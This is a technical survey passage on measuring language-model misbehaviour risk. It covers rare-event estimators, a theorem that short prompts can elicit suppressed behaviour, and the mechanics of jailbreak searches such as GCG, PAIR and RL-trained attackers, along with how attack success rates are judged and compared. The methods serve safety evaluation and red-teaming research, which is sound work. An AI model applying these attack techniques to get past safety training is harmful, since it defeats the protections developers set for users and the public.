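They also introduced an estimator that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It keeps roughly the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current cutoff. Then it raises the cutoff and repeats until the target is the top choice. The estimate is the product of the shares kept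 in each round, so a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ ≈ 10⁻⁹.

The table compares the average loss (lower is better) of the new estimator with that of activation extrapolation, the best of the earlier methods under this scoring.

| Model | New, α = 1.5 | Extrapolation, α = 1.5 | New, α = 2 | Extrapolation, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
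| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

The new estimator does about as well as extrapolation or better when both kinds of error are penalized equally, but much worse when underestimates are penalized more, because extrapolation tends to overestimate. An underestimate is usually the worse mistake in a safety decision, so the new estimator may be the wrong choice there even though it is more accurate in general. The importance-sampling methods, which had come first in Wu and Hilton's comparison, now did worse than extrapolation because many of their estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in the extrapolation code.

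The new estimator takes roughly 300 to 400 times as long as extrapolation for each target. Its lead at α = 1.5 is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the reference probabilities are uncertain. For a target with a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts give only about four hits, so the relative error is 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest hits, the new estimator no longer beat extrapolation on every model. The benchmark still covers only single tokens, in models far smaller than any used as a chatbot.

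Other recent methods can handle whole outputs, but only for one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful outputs more common, then reweight the samples as in importance sampling. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead. They could independently check probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, and for events in that range their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters.

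Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause partway through generating a batch of outputs, copy some of those that seem to be heading towards the undesired behaviour, and drop some of the others, using weights that keep the final estimate unbiased. The samples remain usable if the developer later changes the threshold at which an output counts as undesired. When Liu and colleagues lowered a toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 after sampling, their estimates were off by between 1% and 14%, while two methods that had learned to look for outputs above the old threshold gave estimates about 60% too low. Individual runs can still be unreliable. On a story prompt with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, the better versions of the method were accurate on average over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the estimate.

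### Why an attacker breaks the forecast

The results of all these methods apply to future use only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The low-probability estimators take a distribution of prompts as given, and the methods for whole outputs take a single prompt. The assumption that future prompts will resemble test prompts in this way can be reasonable for ordinary users, since a developer can draw test prompts from past conversations. It can also hold for attackers who keep drawing prompts from one generator, as in the experiments on dangerous substances.

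Importance sampling doesn't account for an attacker who adjusts the prompt based on the model's responses. Suppose one string of 20 tokens, added to a request, always brings out a harmful answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of typing that string at random is about 1 in 10⁹⁴, so an importance sampler that found it would rightly give it almost no weight. The resulting estimate would be correct for random prompts, but it wouldn't measure the risk from someone who can search for the string.

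Searching for bad prompts cannot replace these estimates either. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. Wu and Hilton suggest combining the two concerns by estimating the probability of a catastrophic output over a distribution so broad that every possible prompt has some chance of appearing. In principle, this would include the attacker's string. But if that string were the only one that worked, the estimator would have to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10⁹⁴ from zero, and the existing benchmarks stop at about 1 in a billion.

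## If some probability remains, is there always a prompt that brings the behaviour out?

A behaviour that is very rare in ordinary use can still have one peculiar prompt that brings it out almost every time, but its rarity alone doesn't prove that such a prompt exists. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) uses a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds to prove that one exists if the policy is a certain kind of mixture of good and bad behaviour, and that the prompt may be only a few sentences long.

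### The theorem

The framework scores each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. A policy's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it writes. Wolf and colleagues treat the policy as a distribution over whole texts s and split it into two components:

π(s) = α π₋(s) + (1 − α) π₊(s)

Here π₋ is the ill-behaved component, π₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight on π₋ before any prompt. Sampling a text from such a policy is like tossing a heavily biased coin to choose between an abusive writer and a polite one, then having the chosen writer produce the whole text.

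The theorem has two conditions. The average score of π₋ must be at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two components must also stay distinguishable: after any number of sentences drawn from π₋, the KL divergence between their distributions for the next sentence must average more than β. Then for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the average score of the whole policy below γ + ε. If every sentence scores either −1 or +1 and π₋ writes only bad ones, then γ is −1, and ε = 0.1 corresponds to an elicitation probability above 95%.

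The proof works like Bayesian updating. Someone who reads part of a text can ask which of the two writers produced it. Before the first sentence, the odds of the abusive writer are α/(1 − α). After a prompt s they are

α/(1 − α) · π₋(s)/π₊(s)

By conditional probability, the policy's next sentence comes from the two components in exactly these proportions. The KL divergence is the average of log(π₋/π₊) over sentences drawn from π₋, so n such sentences raise the log odds of π₋ over π₊ by more than βn on average. At least one text of n sentences must raise them by at least the average, and that text serves as the prompt. At the length given by the theorem, the weight left on π₊ is below ε/4, which is too small to raise the average score by ε.

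### What suppression buys

Wolf and colleagues suggest, based on experiments on Llama models, that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. The weight α is then between 1 in 66 million and 1 in 11 trillion. With ε = 0.1, the last two terms of the formula add up to 3.7, so the guaranteed prompt length ranges from (18 + 3.7)/20, or about 1.1 sentences, to (30 + 3.7)/5, or about 6.7 sentences.

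The table shows how the weight on the ill-behaved component changes as the prompt grows, when β = 5 and each sentence adds exactly 5 to the log odds. The second policy starts with a weight 1,000 times smaller.

| Sentences in prompt | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 66 million | 1 in 66 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 440,000 | 1 in 440 million |
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1 in 20,000 |
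| 4 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 99.4% |

Cutting α a thousandfold adds log(1,000)/β, or 6.9/β, to the prompt length. That is 1.4 sentences when β is 5 and about a third of a sentence when β is 20. A developer would have to reduce α below 1 in 10²¹⁵ to raise the guaranteed length to 100 sentences at β = 5. Making the two components harder to tell apart would help much more, since halving β doubles the length.

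Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some other safeguards. If the developer samples n outputs and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the prompt needs another log(n)/β sentences, so choosing the best of 1,000 outputs helps as much as cutting α by a factor of 1,000. A fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's length, because well-behaved text counts as evidence for π₊. The model's polite replies in a conversation have the same effect.

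### The experiment on Llama 2

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an RLHF-trained model, on statements that express the undesired side of a trait, such as disagreeableness. This copy stood in for π₋. They sampled prompts of increasing length from it and gave them to the original chat model.

If the theory is right, the KL divergence between the stand-in and the chat model should start near log 1/α, fall by about β with each sentence, and level off near zero. A line fitted to the first three sentences gave a ratio of log 1/α to β of 3, so the chat model's behaviour should change after about three sentences. Wolf and colleagues then sampled 32 replies after each sentence of ten prompts and labelled the first sentence of each reply by hand. The share of good replies dropped at around the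 predicted length. An opening instruction to behave well delayed the drop by about one sentence.

However, the result depended on the format of the prompts. The stand-in in this test had learned from statements separated by the markers that delimit a user's turn in a chat. Another stand-in learned from similar statements separated by line breaks, and the chat model resisted its prompts. The KL divergence between this second stand-in and the chat model stayed at about 20 or more for agreeableness, and Wolf and colleagues used the pair to estimate β, with the chat model now in the role of π₊. If the second stand-in had been a component of the chat model with a weight in the suggested range, its prompts should have drawn the chat model towards it within a few sentences. The chat model therefore behaved like the theorem's mixture with one prompt format but not the other.

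### Does RLHF make a behaviour easier to single out?

Wolf and colleagues also ran the test on the pretrained Llama 2 13B and estimated β at between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value. This led them to the open conjecture that RLHF may make a behaviour rarer (lower α) but also easier to bring out with a prompt (higher β).

A plausible reason is that if training almost stops the well-behaved component from writing insults, an insult in the prompt becomes stronger evidence for the other component. In an invented example, training raises log 1/α from 5 to 30 and β from 1.5 to 7.5. The behaviour is then about 70 billion times rarer, but with ε = 0.1, the length at which some prompt is guaranteed to bring it out falls from 5.8 sentences to 4.5.

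The fivefold estimate is weak evidence because the two tests used different prompt formats. They separated statements with line breaks for the pretrained model and with turn markers for the chat model, which may account for some of the difference.

In a separate check, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, filled prompts with more and more examples of a behaviour and recorded how much probability the model assigned to the next one. They fitted a curve derived from Bayes' rule, with one parameter for the initial weight on the behaviour and others for how well the model has learned it. They found that instruction tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's initial weight on unsafe behaviours, but that enough examples still brought them back. They concluded that tuning had changed only the initial weight.

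That supports the idea that training reduces α and a prompt can undo the reduction, but not the idea that training also raises β, since changing only the initial weight would leave β unchanged. The training method may matter too. In small models that Arora and colleagues trained from scratch on artificial data, DPO altered the models' knowledge of the behaviours more than supervised fine-tuning did. The good fit also doesn't prove that language models perform Bayesian updating, because a logistic curve with no such interpretation fit about as well. On seven instruction-tuned models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and 0.160 for the logistic curve.

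### How much depends on the mixture

The theorem requires more than a nonzero probability. The softmax function gives practically every text some probability, so that condition alone would make the theorem apply to every behaviour of every language model. If a policy writes an insult with probability 1 in 1,000 at each sentence, regardless of what came before, any series of insults is possible, but no prompt can raise the chance of the next one above 1 in 1,000.

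One can still split this policy into components by letting π₋ be the texts made up entirely of insults. If texts have 100 sentences, the weight on π₋ is 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Each insult in the prompt adds about 6.9 to the log odds, so with ε = 0.1 the formula requires a prompt of just over 100 sentences, which is longer than the text. The theorem is useful in practice only if the bad behaviour persists once it has begun, so that texts that stay bad make up a substantial part of α.

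Real language models adapt to their context, so they are more like the two-writer mixture than like this policy. Wolf and colleagues argue that a model trained on text from many sources is naturally a mixture of those sources, some of them toxic. But later training could teach the model to recover, for instance by apologising after an insult. If it always recovered, no component would stay bad after every prompt.

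Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem's distinguishability condition can be relaxed to let the KL divergence shrink as the prompt grows, provided it shrinks slowly enough. If it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the prompt's length, the guaranteed length rises from 6.7 sentences to at most about 45. If it shrinks so fast that the total evidence never passes some limit, a model with a small enough α is safe from this kind of prompt.

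Ideal reward training could also break the mixture that the theorem assumes. With a reward gap of 10 and λ = 0.2, the optimal policy under a KL penalty would almost never produce an insult, even on a prompt that made the reference model insulting 99.99% of the time. With λ = 2, the same prompt would still produce an insult 98.5% of the time. The theorem's pessimistic conclusion about small α therefore doesn't extend to training that strongly suppresses the behaviour on every prompt, including the attacker's. Actual training covers only a sample of prompts, and the suppression has to generalise to the rest.

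Others have reached similar conclusions without a mixture of behaviours, Su, Kempe and Ullrich by a statistical argument and Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, from the architecture alone. In most modern language models, a layer turns an input vector x into

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

where LN rescales the vector to a limited size and f is continuous. The output of f therefore cannot exceed some maximum length M. To produce a target vector y, the layer needs an input that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side is never further than M from y, so it maps a large enough ball of vectors into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is, and that point is the required input. The same holds for a stack of such layers, however the developer trained them.

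Being able to make any output almost certain with the right input is a stronger property than giving every output some probability. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that some input can make a chosen token almost certain if the token's vector points in a direction that separates it from the others. But the theorem assumes that the attacker can feed the model any vectors, whereas a prompt can use only the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary. They also prove that the property fails when the model's output vector becomes its next input, as in a simplified form of text generation. On GPT-2, they found an input that produced each of the 45 word sequences they tried, including sequences of random words, but they did this by optimising a separate input vector for each output token, which gives far more control than a typed prompt.

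### From existence to an actual attack

An attacker also has to find the prompt. Wolf and colleagues prove that most text samples from π₋ work if they are long enough. With the values they measured for agreeableness, at least 90% of five-sentence samples would work. An attacker has no access to π₋, but the Llama experiment suggests that a fine-tuned copy of the model can take its place, at least when the model's weights are public.

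Prompts made this way are themselves examples of the bad behaviour. Someone who wants insults can write such prompts, but someone who wants dangerous instructions may not be able to. Jiang and Haghtalab note a similar limit to their own result, since an attacker who has to specify the harmful text in full learns nothing new when the model repeats it. They add that forcing only the opening of an answer can raise the probability of a continuation the attacker doesn't already know. They also warn against relying on the difficulty of the search, because a problem that is intractable in the worst case can still be easy often enough for an attacker.

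*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that a system with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many, because an attacker can keep adding irrelevant text to the first. A list of forbidden prompts can therefore never be complete, but the argument does not establish how hard it is to find the first one. It also assumes that prompts can be any length, while real models have a limited context window. Wolf and colleagues suggest that capping prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model. However, a cap based on their estimates of one to seven sentences would rule out many ordinary requests.

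Filters that screen prompts or outputs are a more practical restriction, but they also have limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, how to construct language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones. This means that no efficient filter works for every model, but filters may still work on the models people use, since the result only covers specially constructed ones.

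Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that if training makes harmful outputs less likely without making any of them impossible, adding a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times still leaves the rate of harmful outputs above zero. This can hold only if the filter has to pass on one of the model's outputs, since a filter that refused everything would bring the rate to zero.

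One filter in the experiments sampled up to 64 outputs for each adversarial prompt and passed on the one with the lowest risk score. For Llama 3.2 3B, the harmful rate fell from 42% with one output to 28% with 16, and then only to 26% with 64. For a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the rates for the same numbers of outputs were 24%, 12% and 9%.

Leftover probability alone can't explain these plateaus. If every output to every prompt had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, all 64 outputs would be harmful for only about one prompt in 10²⁴. Either some prompts produced harmful outputs nearly every time, or the filter failed to recognise harmless outputs. The labels may also be wrong, because Dutt and colleagues labelled outputs using keyword rules instead of human judges.

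## How does an adversarial search work, and what counts as success?

In an adversarial search, the attacker searches a set of allowed prompts, such as a fixed request followed by any 20 tokens, for the one with the highest elicitation probability p. This is hard partly because tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't nudge a prompt gradually towards a better one, and partly because p is often too small for sampling to reveal which of two prompts is better. Most automated searches therefore optimise a different quantity that is easier to compute and tends to rise with p.

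### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG. It leaves the request as it is and adds a suffix, chosen to make the model's output begin with a target opening, usually a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. For a prompt x and a target opening with tokens t₁, t₂, …, the loss is

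L(x) = −log π(t | x) = −[log π(t₁ | x) + log π(t₂ | x, t₁) + …]

One pass through the model gives all these terms without generating any text. The loss is informative even when the opening is very unlikely. If the loss falls from 20 to 15, the opening becomes about 150 times more likely, although its probability is still only 3 in 10 million.

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens and changes one token at each step. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing every possible swap would take 640,000 model runs per step, so GCG first uses gradients to make a shortlist. It represents the token at each position as a vector with a 1 in that token's entry and 0 in all others, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to this vector. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if a different token were used, and GCG shortlists the 256 most promising replacements at each position,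 or 5,120 swaps in all. Because this linear estimate is unreliable for a jump between tokens, GCG then picks 512 of these swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats this for 500 steps.

Small differences in a search's design can greatly change how often it succeeds. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, is nearly the same as GCG, except that it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the same batch size, AutoPrompt got the model to output an exact harmful string in 3% of cases, while GCG did so in 57%.

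### Why the target is only a stand-in

An adversarial search can target just the opening of a harmful answer, because a search for one complete text would miss every other form the answer could take. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that a model that begins with harmful text usually continues with more of it. Zou and colleagues restate the request in the target because a single agreeable word would be too easy to obtain, as a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless could also produce it.

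The target opening is still an imperfect sign of the behaviour, because a model may agree to a request and then write something useless, or provide the harmful content without the expected phrase. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, give an example from the HarmBench benchmark in which the request concerns one kind of scam but the supplied target opening names another, and GCG made the model write about the wrong scam. They also point out that the standard openings are unnatural for many newer models, so these openings are hard to elicit even from a model that would readily give a harmful answer in its own style.

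They tested replacing the usual target with an objective that doesn't refer to harm and only makes the first token of the output as unpredictable as possible. On Llama 3.1 8B, after 250 steps, at least one of 50 sampled outputs was harmful for 84% of requests with this objective, compared with 79% with the usual target. With only one output per request, the usual target did better, at 37% compared with 29%. Which objective is the stronger attack therefore depends on how many outputs the attacker can sample.

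### Other ways to search

GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients. Attackers without the weights can optimise suffixes on open models and try them on a closed one. When Zou and colleagues did this in 2023, at least one suffix worked on GPT-3.5 for 86.6% of behaviours, but on Claude 2 for only 2.1%. They suggest that the attack transferred well to GPT-3.5 because one of the open models was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect only the attacker's choice of open models, not the closed model's robustness.

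Another family of methods uses a language model to rewrite prompts. In PAIR, the attacker model receives the target model's reply and a judge's verdict, then generates a new prompt. This requires only the ability to send prompts and read outputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR finds jailbreaks within twenty queries, over 250 times fewer than GCG. Its success depends on the attacker model's skill. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), such attackers are typically less effective than gradient-based algorithms, though the most capable ones match experienced human testers.

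Testers can train an attacker model by reinforcement learning rather than only instructing it. The attacker writes prompts, and its reward is a classifier's score for the target's replies. *Active Attacks* (2025) explains that an attacker that simply maximises its reward keeps exploiting a few weaknesses and leaves the rest unexplored, a familiar problem in reward training. To avoid this, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes variety an explicit goal. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write varied prompts for any behaviour that a tester specifies. These models reached a success rate of 100% on a subset of a benchmark of harmful requests, and 85% when the goal was to make the target state falsehoods. In *Training a General Purpose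 Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), training the attacker also improved its attacks on goals it had never trained on.

An attacker with the weights can also bypass tokens and directly optimise the vectors that represent them, called embeddings, as *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) does with open-weight models. If a model accepts images, the attacker can optimise an image's pixels in a similar way. Carlini and colleagues did this and made every such model they tested produce the chosen toxic text every time, while the text attacks available at the time mostly failed on comparable models. But as with the input vectors in Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, there may be no typed prompt with the same effect as the optimised embeddings or image.

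Human testers need only a chat window. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed records from a platform of hacking challenges for AI systems, where people who used some automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted and those who worked by hand solved 47.6%. The participants chose their own methods, so part of the gap may reflect skill. People also tend to miss the unnatural strings that gradient methods find, but they can find rewordings that GCG cannot. One member of Zou's team elicited nearly all of the behaviours that GCG had failed to elicit from GPT-3.5 by rewording the readable part of each prompt, spending at most 30 seconds on each.

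### What counts as a success

The attack success rate depends on how the outputs are judged and how many outputs each attack may produce. An early rule, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) took from Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the output contained none of about 30 listed phrases, mostly typical of refusals. This rule counts gibberish as a success and a harmful answer containing the word "illegal" as a failure. Later studies mostly use a trained classifier or a language model as the judge.

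The number of outputs matters even with a perfect judge. If a prompt has elicitation probability p and the attacker draws k independent outputs, the chance that at least one is undesired is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| p | k = 1 | k = 50 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% |
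| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.05% | 1% |

With 1,000 outputs, the test roughly checks whether p exceeds 1 in 1,000. It cannot distinguish a prompt that works 1% of the time from one that always works. Zhao and colleagues use this rule to test RePULSe, counting a GCG attack as successful if any of 1,000 outputs falls below the reward threshold.

A similar calculation applies when each attempt uses a new prompt. *SALSA* (2026) describes a model that generates suffixes, which was tested on Llama-2-13b-chat. With one suffix per request, the attack succeeded 5% of the time. The last column shows what the formula predicts if every attempt on every request has a 5% chance of success.

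| Suffixes tried | Measured success | Predicted from p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The prediction is accurate up to about 35 suffixes and then too high, probably because some requests are harder than others. Attacks on the easy requests succeed early, and the remaining requests have a p well below 5%.

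Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that resist N attempts then falls approximately as a power of N:

share resisting N attempts ≈ share resisting n attempts · (n/N)^α

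The exponent α comes from fitting the distribution to a small test. If 100 attempts all fail on 40% of requests and α is 0.5, 1,000 attempts should all fail on about 13%. Feng and colleagues tried three attacks on two models, with two judges and 159 requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula gave an error of 12.0 points, largely because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated p of zero, so its predicted success rate is zero for any number of attempts.

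Which attack works best can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters in the request did worse than a trained suffix generator on a single attempt, but it was ahead after 15 attempts. After 1,000, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the generator.

### Dividing the budget between searching and sampling

In its original form, GCG uses nearly all its compute to improve the prompt and then generates one output. Beyer and colleagues tested whether attackers would do better to stop improving the prompt earlier and sample more outputs. They ran five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on 100 HarmBench requests against four open-weight models, kept the prompt from every step, and sampled many outputs for each. This let them work out afterwards how well any split of compute between improving the prompt and sampling outputs would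 have performed.

Sampling more outputs raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same compute, or matched the original attack's results with as little as a hundredth of the compute. This is largely because one GCG step takes about as much compute as generating 92 outputs of 256 tokens. If each output has a 1% chance of being harmful, an attacker needs 100 outputs on average to get a harmful one, which takes only slightly more compute than one more step. Even a step that made every output harmful would barely reduce the total compute.

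The effect is clear in the results for GCG when Beyer and colleagues fix the number of outputs instead of the compute.

| Model | One output | 50 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after a harmful opening | 6% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers | 3% | 12% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when one output is sampled, but less safe when 50 are. Judge errors inflate the measured attack success rates in both cases. Two people checked 400 outputs that the judge had marked as harmful. They confirmed 59% of those from single-output tests and 54% of those from runs in which the judge had flagged only one of many samples. The similar figures suggest that repeated sampling did not succeed mainly because of the judge's mistakes, though over 40% of the checked outputs in each group were not confirmed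 as harmful.

Beyer and colleagues also checked whether the prompts improved during the attacks. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved on their starting prompts. The other methods got much of their success from good starting prompts or from sampling. GCG mostly reduced refusals, and the harmful share of non-refusals stayed almost constant on three of the four models. A GCG variant that directly rewards harmful content gave much the same pattern, for unclear reasons. These attacks seem mainly to measure how easily a prompt can suppress refusal, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest in the study.

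### Robustness as a cost or a curve

A success rate over a fixed number of attempts doesn't show how many attempts each success took. If an attack succeeds on the first attempt against one model and on the tenth against another, a test that allows ten attempts gives both models the same score. One alternative is to report the number of queries until the first success, which for a fixed prompt averages 1/p, where p is the probability that a single query succeeds. Feng and colleagues instead count the attempts needed to succeed on 95% of requests. For the letter-altering attack on Llama 3.1 8B, this took 484 attempts, close to the 466 they had predicted from a test with 200 attempts. Another possible measure is prompt length, which Wolf and colleagues use in their theorem.

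Queries are a poor unit for comparing attacks, since one GCG step involves hundreds of runs of the model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead count arithmetic operations, including those used to run any attacker model and judge. They plot the success rate against the average compute spent per request and find the compute at which success reaches 50%. On an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed prompt templates all succeeded on every request within ten steps. But reaching 50% took 59 trillion operations with GCG, 11 trillion with PAIR and 9 trillion with the templates.

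Compute is also a distorted measure of robustness. GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate on a model with 7 billion parameters as on one from the same family with 0.5 billion, but part of that increase arises simply because each run of a larger model uses more compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues also stopped every attack after ten steps, which is reasonable for PAIR but only a fiftieth of the usual length of a GCG run. An infinite compute requirement in their results therefore means only that ten steps were not enough.

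A short search budget can also exaggerate how much a defence helps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared a retrieval model, which ranks texts by relevance, before and after training against attacks. The training seemed to help much more when the search ran for at most 128 steps than when a wider search ran for up to 512. A full curve shows such differences up to the largest budget tried.

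### When a search finds nothing

Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions to find out whether searches had failed because the models were robust or because the searches were weak. They ran GPT-2 on up to a million short token sequences placed before fragments of Wikipedia text, and recorded cases where a sequence made the model produce a very rare next token. They then tested whether two leading attacks could find any sequence with the same effect. The better attack, ARCA, solved 11% of the cases and the other solved 3%. When the attacks could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution, these rates rose to only 31% and 9.5%.

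The same attacks had succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid toxic output. Given the test results, Carlini and colleagues declined to call Vicuna robust and conjectured that a better search would break it. A month later, GCG made Vicuna produce exact harmful strings in 88% of cases. The set-ups differed, since Carlini and colleagues placed the attack after an ordinary conversation, but nobody had weakened Vicuna by retraining it between the two studies.

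GCG also misses prompts that would work. When it optimised a separate suffix for each request to Llama 2, it succeeded on 56% of them. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 others. The two tests used different requests, but the separate searches could also have found a shared suffix, so in many of the first test's failures, a working suffix probably existed and GCG didn't find it.

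Taking more samples from the prompts a search found can't rule out a worse prompt that it missed. If the best prompt from a search yields 1,000 clean outputs, the rule of three puts the probability that this prompt elicits the behaviour below about 0.3%, but another prompt could still elicit it almost every time. A failed search is therefore informative only to the extent that the same search succeeds on models known to have a prompt that elicits the behaviour. Even that may not be enough for a model with a new defence, because adaptive attacks have often broken defences that standard searches could not.

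## When can the attack success rates of two models be compared?

An attack success rate depends on the whole test as well as on the model. In the previous section, changing only the number of outputs per prompt reversed the order of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out when two such rates support a conclusion about which model is safer or which attack is stronger. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates future patients' chance of survival.

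To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which distribution the harmful requests come from, and the conditions of the attack, such as the search budget and the attacker's access to the model. Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another doesn't meet this condition, however many patients take part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its probability. A test isn't valid if its "harmful" requests are harmless or its judge makes systematic mistakes. A significance test deals only with chance variation, so it can't correct a comparison that fails either condition.

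### One attempt against the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues' first example is a study of generation exploitation, an attack that varies the settings used to sample outputs. On Llama 2 13B chat, the researchers reported a success rate of 89% for this attack and 31% for GCG. The GCG figure came from one output per request. For generation exploitation, they sampled eight outputs under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If a single output has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% doesn't show which attack is stronger. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the suffixes it produces as it runs.

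Chouldechova and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on the 7B and 13B chat models, with 49 outputs for every request and setting. The success rate of a single output stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is), but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature because the successes spread over more requests. Suppose the success rate with one output is 20%. If a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the best-of-49 rate is also 20%. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the best-of-49 rate is over 99.9%.

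Sending a plain request many times can work about as well as an elaborate attack. A published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts per request, reported a success rate of 88% for the best method on Llama 2 7B chat. Its baseline, a single attempt with the plain request, had a success rate of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, at least one output counted as a success for 83% of the requests. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but much of the best method's apparent advantage over the baseline came from the extra attempts.

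That set of requests also had a validity problem. Ten of them were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate it in only one case. Answering would arguably violate it in seven cases and clearly would not in the other two. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

### Prompts, implementation and judging

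*Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) examines how large such problems are in practice. It divides a safety evaluation into three stages: choosing the prompts, running the attack, and generating and judging the outputs.

Common sets of harmful prompts contain 100 to 500 items, and some studies use as few as 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 42% to 58%. If two models are tested on separate sets of 150 prompts and have success rates near 50%, the rates must differ by about 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt usually reduces this margin. Using the same prompts doesn't correct the bias that arises if one developer trained on prompts from the benchmark, which can make that model look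 more robust than it is.

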